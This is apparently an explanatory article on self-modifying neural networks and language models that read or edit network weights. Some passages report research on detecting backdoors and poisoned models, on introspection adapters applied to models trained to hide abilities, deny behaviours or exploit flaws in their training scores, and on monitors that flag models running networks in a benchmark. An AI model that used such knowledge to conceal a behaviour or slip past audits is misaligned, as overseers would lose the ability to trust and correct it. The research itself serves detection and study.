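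Mazzawi and Wunder (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extend this idea to transformers with many blocks. They credit Dherin and colleagues (2025) with finding that a prompt's influence corresponds to an implicit weight update. In the example, the required update depends on the word. If the prompt raises another word's activation from 1 to 2, the weight has to be 4 instead of 3. Mazzawi and Wunder also derive a way to condense a prompt into token-independent vectors and matrices, which could turn text into reusable weight changes. In the example, no single weight could exactly reproduce the prompt's effect on both words.

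If anything with the effect of a weight change counted as self-modification, every language model that reads a prompt would modify itself. This supports the sceptic, but by similar reasoning, ordinary trained weights are also a memory. For each training example, gradient descent updates a linear layer's weights by adding the outer product of an error signal and an input. The trained weights therefore equal the starting weights plus a sum of stored pairs. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this form to trace a network's predictions back to its training examples.

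Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) accept this consequence in *Nested Learning*. They count any update that an input causes as memory, and they describe pre-training as learning from one extremely long context. On this view, calling fast weights "only a memory" doesn't set them apart, because everything a network learns is memory. The useful question is whether some kinds of memory differ in ways that affect what a network can do.

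### Three replies to the objection

Most recurrent networks are nonlinear, so a memory can alter how they process later inputs, as a change of weights does. If a unit outputs zero below some threshold, a strongly negative hidden state h can switch off its response to all later inputs. An LSTM multiplies its signals by gates that depend on its hidden state. One reply, that a memory merely stores something, does hold for the simplest recurrent networks. If the output is w × x + h, the hidden state shifts the output by the same amount for every x, while a change in w alters the response to x itself.

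Tests on formal languages also count against this reply. Behrouz and colleagues ran the same kind of test that DeltaNet had failed and the SRWM had passed, and included an LSTM. The LSTM and the SRWM scored 100% on every task, while DeltaNet failed the same three tasks as before. The LSTM keeps its weights fixed and DeltaNet changes some of its own, so changing weights was neither necessary nor sufficient for success on these tasks.

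A better reply is that an SRWM also changes the weights that generate its updates, so the same input can produce a different key when it is repeated. This cannot happen within a single DeltaNet layer.

This difference is less clear in a whole network. Schlag and colleagues note that in a stack of DeltaNet layers, the inputs to every layer after the first carry information about earlier tokens. The later layers' keys and learning rates therefore also depend on the context. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains that even in the first layer, the update depends on the current fast weights, because the delta rule reads the old value before correcting it. An ordinary recurrent network has similar feedback, since each change to its hidden state depends on the current hidden state. The feedback in the SRWM takes a more direct route.

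The remaining reply is that a fast weight matrix can hold much more than a hidden state. With 128 hidden units, an ordinary recurrent network carries 128 numbers from step to step, while a 128 × 128 fast matrix carries 16,384. To carry as many, an ordinary network would need 16,384 hidden units, with about 268 million weights between them. This is a large practical advantage, but DeltaNet has it without any self-reference, and it supports the sceptic's view that these networks have a large memory.

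### Gradient descent inside a layer

Three newer designs make the line between memory and learning even harder to draw. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced test-time-training (TTT) layers, whose memory is itself a small model f with weights W. For each token x, the layer takes a gradient step on the loss

ℓ = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

so that f learns to predict one view of the token, θ_V x, from another, θ_K x. It then produces its output by applying f to a third view, θ_Q x. Ordinary training sets the three θ matrices in advance, and they stay fixed while the layer reads a text.

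A gradient step can be a way of remembering as well as learning. If f is a single matrix, the step is a delta-rule update, with θ_K x as the key and θ_V x as the value. If W also starts at zero, the step size is 1/2, and every gradient uses the starting weights, then the layer computes exactly linear attention. Sun and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter".

The language models had up to 1.3 billion parameters. On books, the models with TTT layers kept improving their predictions as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, as a transformer did, while Mamba, a modern recurrent network, stopped improving after 16,000. A two-layer network used as f handled long contexts better than a single matrix did, but it was slow to run.

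An experiment with smaller models is more informative about the objection. The version equivalent to linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23 (lower is better), and a series of changes reduced this to 11.09. The largest single reduction, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from computing gradients at weights that were updated every 16 tokens, instead of at the starting weights, so that earlier changes could influence later ones.

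Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine such a memory with attention over a limited window. They treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, because a token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient. The update also includes momentum, a decaying sum of earlier gradients, so the memory keeps changing for a while after a surprising token. Another mechanism lets old content fade. They report that Titans can handle contexts of more than two million tokens and find hidden facts in long texts more accurately than the baselines.

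*Titans Revisited* (2025), a later reimplementation, confirms that the memory reduces the information lost when a model processes a text in chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning at test time. A network apparently has to learn how to use a changing memory before the changes help.

### Hope and its offshoot for images

In TTT layers and Titans, the maps that produce keys and values stay fixed while the memory changes. Hope, the architecture that Behrouz and colleagues propose in *Nested Learning*, changes these maps too. It has separate small networks for the stored content, the keys, the values, the learning rate and the retention (how much old content to keep), all of which change as it processes the text. Each network also produces its own target by applying itself to the current value, much as the SRWM applies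 itself to its own query.

This self-modifying part feeds into a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, so slower blocks can retain what faster ones have overwritten. To speed up training, Hope computes the keys, values and gradients for a whole chunk of text using the weights it had at the start of the chunk.

With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, 55.6% for TTT and 53.4% for a transformer. Hope was weaker than the transformer at exact recall. When the models had to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 78.2%, Titans 75.4% and the transformer 94.2%. A transformer keeps every key and value, while Hope and Titans have to compress them.

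In the task with the most striking results, models learn two unfamiliar languages one after the other. An ordinary model lost most of what it had learned from the context, while a version with three additional memory levels nearly matched the ordinary model's score from learning each language separately. However, these models use standard attention in place of the self-modifying part, so the results support the use of slower memory levels, not self-modification.

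Freezing parts of Hope gives more direct evidence. With the key map fixed, perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.77 and reasoning accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.9%. With the value map fixed, the figures were 13.90 and 55.1%. Fixing the query map hardly changed perplexity, but the paper is inconsistent here because it elsewhere describes that map as already fixed. A sceptic could still object that freezing a map leaves fewer numbers free to change, so the network may do worse because it has less memory, not because it can no longer modify how it learns.

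A follow-up from September 2026 largely removes this ambiguity. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted Hope to images and replaced its small networks with plain matrices and vectors. Their equations show that at each step, one and the same matrix T multiplies all five memories:

M_new = M_old × T

As in the basic SRWM, the five memories that "co-evolve" therefore amount to fixed starting values and one shared changing matrix.

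The frozen version, in which only the content memory can change, still has one changing matrix of the same size, so any loss of accuracy must come from something other than reduced storage. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, was 81.7%, compared with 82.3% for the full version. Letting the memory influence its own updates seems to help, but only slightly. Peng and colleagues report one figure per version, without a spread across training runs, and scanning each image in one direction instead of four lowered accuracy slightly more, by 0.7 points. The frozen version performed about as well as two other image networks from 2026 that use test-time training, ViT³ (81.6%) and Vision-TTT (81.8%).

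The feedback can also cause instability, because when a memory sets its own learning rate and keys, a large change can lead to an even larger one. Training broke down early when Peng and colleagues removed a cap on the step size. With all their controls in place, the overall size of the memories cannot grow while the network scans an image, at least when it updates them token by token.

### Which differences remain

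The table compares the six designs as their developers normally run them.

| Design | What changes during a sequence | Can the maps that issue the changes change? | What stays fixed | Do changes outlast the sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | Hidden state, no weights | No | All weights | No |
| DeltaNet | Fast matrix | No | Slow weights, delta rule | No |
| SRWM | The whole matrix | Yes, within the span of its starting columns | Update equations | No |
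| TTT layer | Weights of the inner model | No | The three views, the loss | No |
| Titans | Weights of the memory network, momentum | No | Key, value and query maps | No |
| Hope | Content, key, value, learning-rate and retention networks | Yes | Query map, form of the update | Not in the self-modifying part; slower blocks vary by version |

The changing numbers in each design in the table can be described as either weights or activations, since each design is also a recurrent system with a fixed formula. Calling an update "learning", "attention" or "memory" is likewise a choice of description, as the TTT layer that computes linear attention shows. Behrouz and colleagues even apply "self-referential" to ordinary gradient descent, because the error signal depends on the current weights. But this usage obscures an important difference, since that signal usually also depends on correct answers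 from outside the network.

The third column describes a real difference, because an experimenter can freeze the maps and measure what happens. In the SRWM and Hope, the memory affects its own updates in a way that it does not in a single DeltaNet layer. But an ordinary recurrent network can have such feedback without changing a weight. The sceptic is therefore right that rewriting weights does not by itself put a network in a separate class, although memories of the same size are not all equally useful.

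Changes also differ in how long they last, but this depends on the surrounding program, not on whether the changed number is a weight or part of a hidden state. A program can save an LSTM's hidden state and load it a year later, or discard an SRWM's weights after every sequence. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's selection program kept modified weights from one round to the next. The entries in the last column would therefore be different if the developers had made other choices, whereas a language model's edit to its stored weights is meant to last from the start.

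## Language models that read weights

A language model needs some idea of what a network's weights do before it can edit them deliberately. It can read the weights as data, either as text or as lists of numbers like those it converts words into, or it can run with the weights in place and describe how its behaviour has changed. Reading weights as data works in principle for any network, but running with them works only if they fit the model's own architecture.

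### One function, many lists of numbers

Weights are hard to read partly because very different lists of weights can define the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, which output zero whenever the signal they receive is negative. The weights into the units are 2 and −1, and the weights out of them are 3 and 5. An input of 1 gives the units the values 2 and 0, so the network outputs 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the list from 2, −1, 3, 5 to −1, 2, 5, 3, but the network still gives the same output for every input.

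| | Weights in | Weights out | Output for 1 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Units swapped | −1, 2 | 5, 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last row averages the first two weight by weight, and the resulting network computes a different function. Comparing networks weight by weight can therefore mislead even when they compute the same function.

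*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such swaps as perhaps the most studied of several symmetries that change the weights without changing the network's function. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. A reader has to work out what a hidden unit does from its connections, because the unit's place in the list doesn't indicate its function. Some networks also allow rescaling, as when the two-weight network's 0.5 and 3 became 1 and 1.5.

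The data determine which pixel each input stands for and which class each output stands for, but not what each hidden neuron stands for. The weights in a network's first and last layers therefore keep part of their meaning, and most of the successes in reading raw weights involve those layers.

### A model trained to read tiny transformers

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. Each transformer has a single layer and assigns four-token sequences to ten classes. A learned conversion turns each row of a weight matrix into one input vector for the language model, instead of text, and adds a tag identifying the matrix. Every training step uses a different transformer, so the language model has to learn the calculation and can't memorise the answers.

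It began with the basic operation of multiplying a list of weights by a list of activations and adding up the results. Accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%, but it never rose without the tags.

Chaining several operations together was much harder. The next task was a whole transformer block, with two matrix multiplications, an activation function between them, and a final step that adds the result to the block's input. Accuracy stopped rising at 45%. A classifier that sees only the block's input and none of its weights scores 45.1%, so the language model had apparently learned to ignore the weights too. Kabra and colleagues then split up the work so that the language model runs five times, doing one matrix multiplication each time, and ordinary code does the steps in between. This raised accuracy on unseen transformers to 99%.

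That figure shows that a language model can take in the numbers intact. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because a few lines of code can multiply matrices exactly and an outside program determines the order of the steps.

Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The training questions were about harmless faults, such as units that never respond, and none of the roughly 4,400 training networks had a backdoor. In a test on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the reader rated a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 93% of the time (guessing would give 50%). At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false.

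With four kinds of attack, the score fell to 0.81, ranging from 0.74 to 0.89 depending on the kind. One hand-made statistic scored 0.93 on the standard attack but only 0.45 on a fainter version, so the trained reader is the safer choice against an unknown attacker. The reader probably doesn't work by simulating the network, because starting from the model trained to simulate transformers lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues say that it detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism.

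### Naming games from raw numbers

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, can read weights as plain text. They called reading weights and writing them directly "weight-space programming". In a replication, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute used the same four networks, each of which plays a small video game on a 10 × 10 grid. In three runs per network, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on how the numbers were arranged. The ability is recent, as Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks.

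Much of the answer is visible in the first layer. The prompt states what each input channel represents, such as the player or an obstacle, so every first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. If that kind of object never appears on that square, the weights for that pair get no gradient in training and keep their small starting values. A plot of the weights' sizes is therefore close to a map of the board, and people can see Breakout's paddle row or Pac-Man's maze in it without a language model.

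To find out whether Astra reads more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games and asked about each three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action hits the mole | The nine holes and the game's name | How the player hits a mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The way down past moving hazards to a moving target | That the ship fires the hazards; it named Frogger every time |
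| A player on the middle row shoots up and down | In one run, that "up" and "down" fire shots | The shooting in the other two runs; in all three, that missed shots come back round |

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was not simply guessing the layouts. But Astra mostly failed to work out the rules of the games, which depend on how the hidden units combine their inputs. Goworek and colleagues point out that an audit would need to catch behaviour that depends on these combinations.

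A network made of simple switches is easier for language models to read than a trained one. Astra had written a Breakout network with 815 non-zero weights, and Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated it into a Python program. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The difference in readability comes more from the networks than from the models reading them, because the written network follows a short list of rules, while gradient descent spreads a function over nearly all the weights.

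### Familiar answers for unfamiliar images

Ahmed removed the labels that had helped with the games and gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers as text, without tools, class names or any description of the images. It correctly identified the training data of two networks as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. As evidence, it cited a real pattern in the weights into the ten outputs, which fall into two groups that match the collection's vehicles and animals.

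Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to other outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. The model found the two groups in their new places but still named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. For example, it labelled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. The model also misread a network that was 99.57% accurate on satellite images. It described animal photographs, and it labelled the output for trees "frog" because a green feature favoured that output.

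The model's arithmetic was much better than its interpretations. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, using statistics that some layers store during training. By default, each update multiplies these values by 0.9 when new data add little, and they were near 0.729, which is 0.9³. According to its own accounts, the model read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones, where the order of the units carries no information.

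Ahmed concludes that the model combines local arithmetic with its knowledge of famous datasets. He ran most tests only once and never asked the model to calculate a network's output for a given image, which would directly test whether it can trace a signal through all the layers. The model may be unable to do that calculation by hand for 125,000 weights in one reply.

In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), language models can use tools to run calculations on a network's weights, while a monitor checks for attempts to run the network. The benchmark reorders and, where possible, rotates the hidden units of its test networks without changing what they compute, so remembering the position of a weight in a published model doesn't help. Its ten reading tasks include identifying a game, finding the parts of a transformer that copy earlier text, and working out what a model learned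 from further training.

| Model | Average reading score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 |

These scores are lower bounds, because runs that the monitor flags count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had yet done so. With only one or two runs per task, the small gap between Haiku and Sonnet means little. The ten-task average also doesn't show how much of the success came from small networks with a recognisable input layer.

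### Audits of poisoned models

Reading weights could help find hidden behaviour without guessing the input that triggers it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million parameters. They trained one model to write gibberish after a certain keyword, then gave Astra its weights and those of a clean model and said that one of the two was poisoned. Astra could open the files but not run code.

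Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been part of the training from the start. In that condition, the two models came from separate training runs and differed a great deal. When the poison was instead added through a little extra training on the clean model, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. All the runs in each condition used the same pair of models, so the perfect score shows that Astra was consistent on one pair, but not that it would identify other poisoned models.

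Astra's explanations were wrong, and no run found the trigger keyword. In the model poisoned from the start, some rare tokens had input weights that showed signs of training, and Astra took these tokens for the trigger. The signs more likely came from training on the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary. Astra mostly concluded that the other model had been trained to stop writing early.

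Adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour, gave a similar result. Given two adapters, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, although the cases were not independent because they all drew on the same four adapters. Astra never worked out that the malicious adapters made the model lie or run a scam. When the malicious adapter acted only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. The original MIT report describes a comparable limit. According to Ahmed's summary, Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could when it also inspected their attention patterns, which come from running the models.

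In all these experiments the weights belonged to another network, usually a far smaller one. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* says the models in the MIT work were thousands of times smaller than Astra. In the same article, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments of this kind by people. A large model cannot read its own weights this way, because written out as text they would fill tens of thousands of context windows.

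### Training a model to say what has changed

A model doesn't need to receive its weights as text to say something about them, because it already runs on them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use this in a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Choose a topic, such as basketball, and have a language model write answers that refer to it.
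2. Train a copy of a base model on those answers. The change in the copy's weights is the weight difference, and the topic is its label.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics.
4. Train one adapter across all the copies. Each step adds the adapter to a copy, asks "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusts only the adapter, so that the right answer becomes more likely.
5. Add the finished adapter to a model with a new weight difference and ask the same question.

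In the first experiment, each altered model mentions its topic only if the user's message begins with a code containing the right three digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 weight differences and tested it on 100 others, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter, compared with 1.21 when the altered models were asked directly without it. The adapter received no code, but it did about as well as asking 20 ordinary questions with the correct code in front of them. The adapter also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training.

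In the second experiment, each weight difference came from training on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and the adapter had to supply the headline. It scored 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.00 for a direct question.

Neither adapter could do the other's task. With Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the news adapter 1.22 on topics, hardly better than no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training sets. They also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test cases with each of five models.

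### Why the trigger stays hidden

A simplified calculation shows why a topic is easier to report than its trigger. In the first experiment, each weight difference adds one outer product, v ⊗ k, to each of the model's weight matrices. For an activation x, this changes a layer's output by v multiplied by the dot product of x and k. Suppose v = (3, 4) and k = (1, −1).

| Activation x | Score of x and k | Change in the output |
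|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (5, 4) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | none |

Any activation with a nonzero score reveals the direction of v, which determines how the output changes, but only a single number about k, which determines when it changes. The adapter can therefore find the topic by partly setting off the behaviour, but to find the trigger it would have to reconstruct k from its scores. This is only a sketch, because real models have many layers with activation functions between them. Goel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, partly as speculation, in which reporting a topic requires only some variant of the behaviour, while reporting a trigger requires inverting a detector.

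They leave open whether their method interprets weights or activations. In one respect it interprets activations, because the model isn't given the weights' values and a weight difference can influence the answer only through the activations it changes. If every relevant score is zero, as in the last row, the difference has no effect and the model cannot report it. The model reports the effects of running on its weights, but it doesn't take them as input by the definition used for the two-weight network.

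### Models that hide what they have learned

Goel and colleagues expected larger and more varied training to help an adapter transfer to new tasks. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Introspection Adapters* with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained their main adapter on about 600 altered versions of the model, whose habits ranged from mentioning tidal pools to playing down fire risks. A second stage of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They then applied the adapter to altered models from other research projects, including some trained to deny their behaviour.

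| Altered models | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models with a hidden behaviour | An investigating agent identified it in 59% of runs | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models that answer encrypted harmful requests | A summary of the reports identified this in 57.8% of runs | None given |
| One model that exploits flaws in how its training scored answers | Admitted 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
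| 2 models that hide their abilities | 33.0% of answers claimed such hiding | 15.8% for other misbehaving models |

The scoring in the first two rows is lenient, because the investigating agent could make ten guesses and the summary five, and one correct guess was enough. In the last row, for which Shenoy and colleagues used a slightly different adapter, roughly one answer in six claimed hidden abilities in models that weren't hiding any. Still, the adapter transferred to behaviours it wasn't trained on, unlike the earlier ones. Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger model the most important reason. In a separate test, accuracy on new behaviours rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion, while models without an adapter stayed below 10% at every size.

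The reports had gaps similar to those in the trigger experiment. The models reported answering harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages. The model that exploited its scoring reported many separate habits but not the aim behind them.

### Reading a difference on another model

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) object that the adapters in both earlier methods always report something, even when the weight difference contains nothing. They instead train a complete model, the Reader, to abstain in such cases. A program temporarily adds a weight difference to the Reader's weights, prompts it to describe the change, and then removes the difference. In a quarter of the training cases, the program adds either nothing or random noise, and the correct answer is that there is nothing to describe. The questions give no hint of the subject,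 so all information about it must come from the weight difference.

On new weight differences, at least one of 100 attempts was right for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts, so a user would already need to know which attempt to believe. Much of the contrast with Goel and colleagues' results probably comes from the task, since their adapters always answered the same question, and one word for a topic is easier to produce than a particular fact. The weight difference does help. The right one made each token of the correct description about 13% more likely on average than a mismatched one of the same type did, judging by the difference in loss that Chen and colleagues report.

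The Reader starts as a copy of the model whose changes it describes, but training then changes all its weights. A weight difference added to the Reader is therefore combined with weights other than those it was made for. The Reader describes a change that another model learned, even though that change is briefly part of its own weights.

The altered models with introspection adapters come closer to describing themselves, because the change they report is a permanent part of them. But they cannot compare their weights with the originals, and the adapter that lets them answer changes them further. They also mostly describe what recent training added, not the rest of the model.

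In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues started from a model that already had a hidden behaviour and trained an adapter on altered versions of that model, without ever teaching the adapter to report the behaviour. They then added the adapter to the starting model. For the two behaviours they tried, 8% and 10% of the model's answers described the behaviour, compared with none without the adapter. When the behaviour came from later training instead, the rates were 22% and 26%. The adapter can therefore sometimes get a model to describe a behaviour it had from the start, but it usually fails.

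## Language models that edit their own weights

A language model can influence its own weights indirectly by writing the text it is trained on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which the model writes a "self-edit" consisting of training text and, optionally, settings such as the learning rate. A training program then runs gradient descent on the text. Reinforcement learning teaches the model beforehand to write useful self-edits by rewarding those that improve its performance after the training step.

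In one test, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after also training on its self-edits. On a small selection of grid puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. When the model made several self-edits in a row, the later ones gradually erased some of what it had learned from the earlier ones. Fan and colleagues point out that SEAL still changes the weights by gradient descent, so the model doesn't change its own weights in the sense defined for the two-weight network.

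### Stopping a small model from repeating itself

Weight-space programming does not use an optimiser. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced it in work published on 2 November 2026, in which they also had GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python and do up to 50 rounds of test runs on practice problems, but could not use gradients.

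The small model tended to repeat the same text until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, as it did in 85 of the first 96 test answers. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the hidden state, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in its numbers. Layers 15 and 19 were adding this pattern, and Astra weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

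| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that reached the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

As the last row shows, Astra improved the score mostly by getting the model to finish more of its answers, which made its existing ability usable. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, gives that row's figures as results for MATH-500. Before the edit, the model finished only about 7% of its answers, so it could hardly have scored above 7.9%, however good its mathematics. Afterwards it finished about 67%, and 48.1% of all answers were correct, which is roughly 72% of those it finished.

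A second experiment, on another small model called Gemma 3 270M, supports this reading. Gemma rarely repeats itself, and Astra's best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single cause that a local edit could remove. Takehi and colleagues concluded that weight-space programming can remove obstacles to an ability but can't necessarily create the ability.

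The gain also depends on the test conditions. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. They add that the MIT group ran most of its conditions only once. The location of the edit varies too. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists three edits meant to improve the same model's mathematics, and all three change one matrix in layer 23 instead of layers 15 and 19. One alters 1,023 numbers in a single column, while another alters nearly two million. A fault that shows up as repetition may therefore have no single location in the weights, and a successful edit doesn't prove that its author found the cause.

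### Writing networks and repairing them

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write a whole network that plays Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. Astra's network scored 517, while a network of the same shape that they trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps scored 25. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because other researchers have reported a score of 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, although their set-up may differ. Goworek and colleagues did replicate Astra's ability to write such networks, with scores of 514, 550 and 307. Astra's networks also averaged 515 on two altered versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down, so Astra was not recalling a network it had seen.

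These networks work like compiled programs, which are instructions translated into a lower-level form. In the network that Goworek and colleagues analyzed, the first layer predicts where the ball will land and the second moves the paddle there. The network uses 6 of its 32 first-layer units and ignores the bricks. Slightly older models could devise such a strategy but could not translate it into weights. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31.

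Handwritten digit recognition has no short program to translate. Astra wrote networks for this task without access to any images, and they classified 49.6% of digits correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7%. Astra built detectors for strokes, loops and bars from its general knowledge of what digits look like. The networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

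This method works better for factual knowledge if the model writing the weights can choose the architecture. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave three frontier models ten example questions and asked them to write networks for a four-option science test. All three models chose a table with one fact per row. Claude Opus 5.5's table scored 50.8% on the first attempt, compared with 36.1% when it had to write a small transformer. Deleting a row changed about one of the 3,530 answers, so errors were easy to trace and correct. But Qwen3.5-0.8B, after ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning, scored 82.1% on the same test.

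Repairing an existing language model is harder than writing a small network. WeightBench, a benchmark by Marasini and colleagues, scores an edit by multiplying its improvement by a penalty for damage to other abilities. A 10% drop in those abilities lowers the score by 20%. Another track involves judging whether a requested edit is possible, and an edit counts as impossible if it would need knowledge the model never had.

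| Editing model | Repairing | Writing | Recognising impossible edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.571 | 0.863 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.829 | 0.492 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.569 | 0.500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.187 | 0.000 | 0.181 |

GPT-6.1-sol has the highest repair score, but it skipped the four tasks on models that repeat themselves, so its score is not quite comparable with the others. Of the other four models, only Opus (on three tasks) and Sonnet (on one) scored above zero on those tasks, which resemble the one that Astra solved. Guessing would score about 0.5 in the last column, so no model could tell a blocked ability from a missing one.

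### A session of self-rewriting

Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights rather than another network's. They call this self-rewriting. Their main experiments use the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Each session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. On every turn, the model then takes one of three actions:

- It runs Python code that can read and replace its weights.
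- It requests answers to practice problems from the original weights, the edited weights or both.
- It requests the hidden states that its weights produce on texts of its choice.

A session allows 200 code runs and 20 requests for answers or hidden states. Fan and colleagues call each request a "forward pass", although it involves far more than one run of the model from input to output. In the eight main sessions, one request can produce 128 answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and each token takes a separate run of the model.

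The surrounding software blocks gradients and optimisers. It also rejects any edit that multiplies a whole matrix by one number, because this would act like changing the randomness of sampling. The instructions forbid another shortcut, making the model stop thinking early whatever the problem.

The model can check whether an edit helps with a paired test, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, the software subtracts the share of correct answers without the edit from the share with it. The average of these differences is the estimated gain. If four problems, with two answers each, give differences of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, the estimated gain is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so it is still quite uncertain. Pairing removes much of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others, but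 some noise remains because even the same weights and seed don't always reproduce an answer.

### The edit on a 2 × 2 matrix

One of the helper functions in the session computes

W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

where W is a matrix whose output a layer adds to the hidden state, u is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. Suppose W has the rows (6, −4) and (8, 3), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The calculation goes as follows:

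1. uᵀW measures how much each column of W points along u. For the first column this is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10, and for the second it is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.
2. Multiplying by u turns these measurements back into a matrix, with rows (6, 0) and (8, 0). This is the part of W that writes along u.
3. With α = 0.5, subtracting half of that part leaves the rows (3, −4) and (4, 3).

For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (2, 11) to (−1, 7). Its component along u falls from 10 to 5, while the component at right angles to u stays at 5. The edit therefore weakens one pattern in the layer's output without changing the rest.

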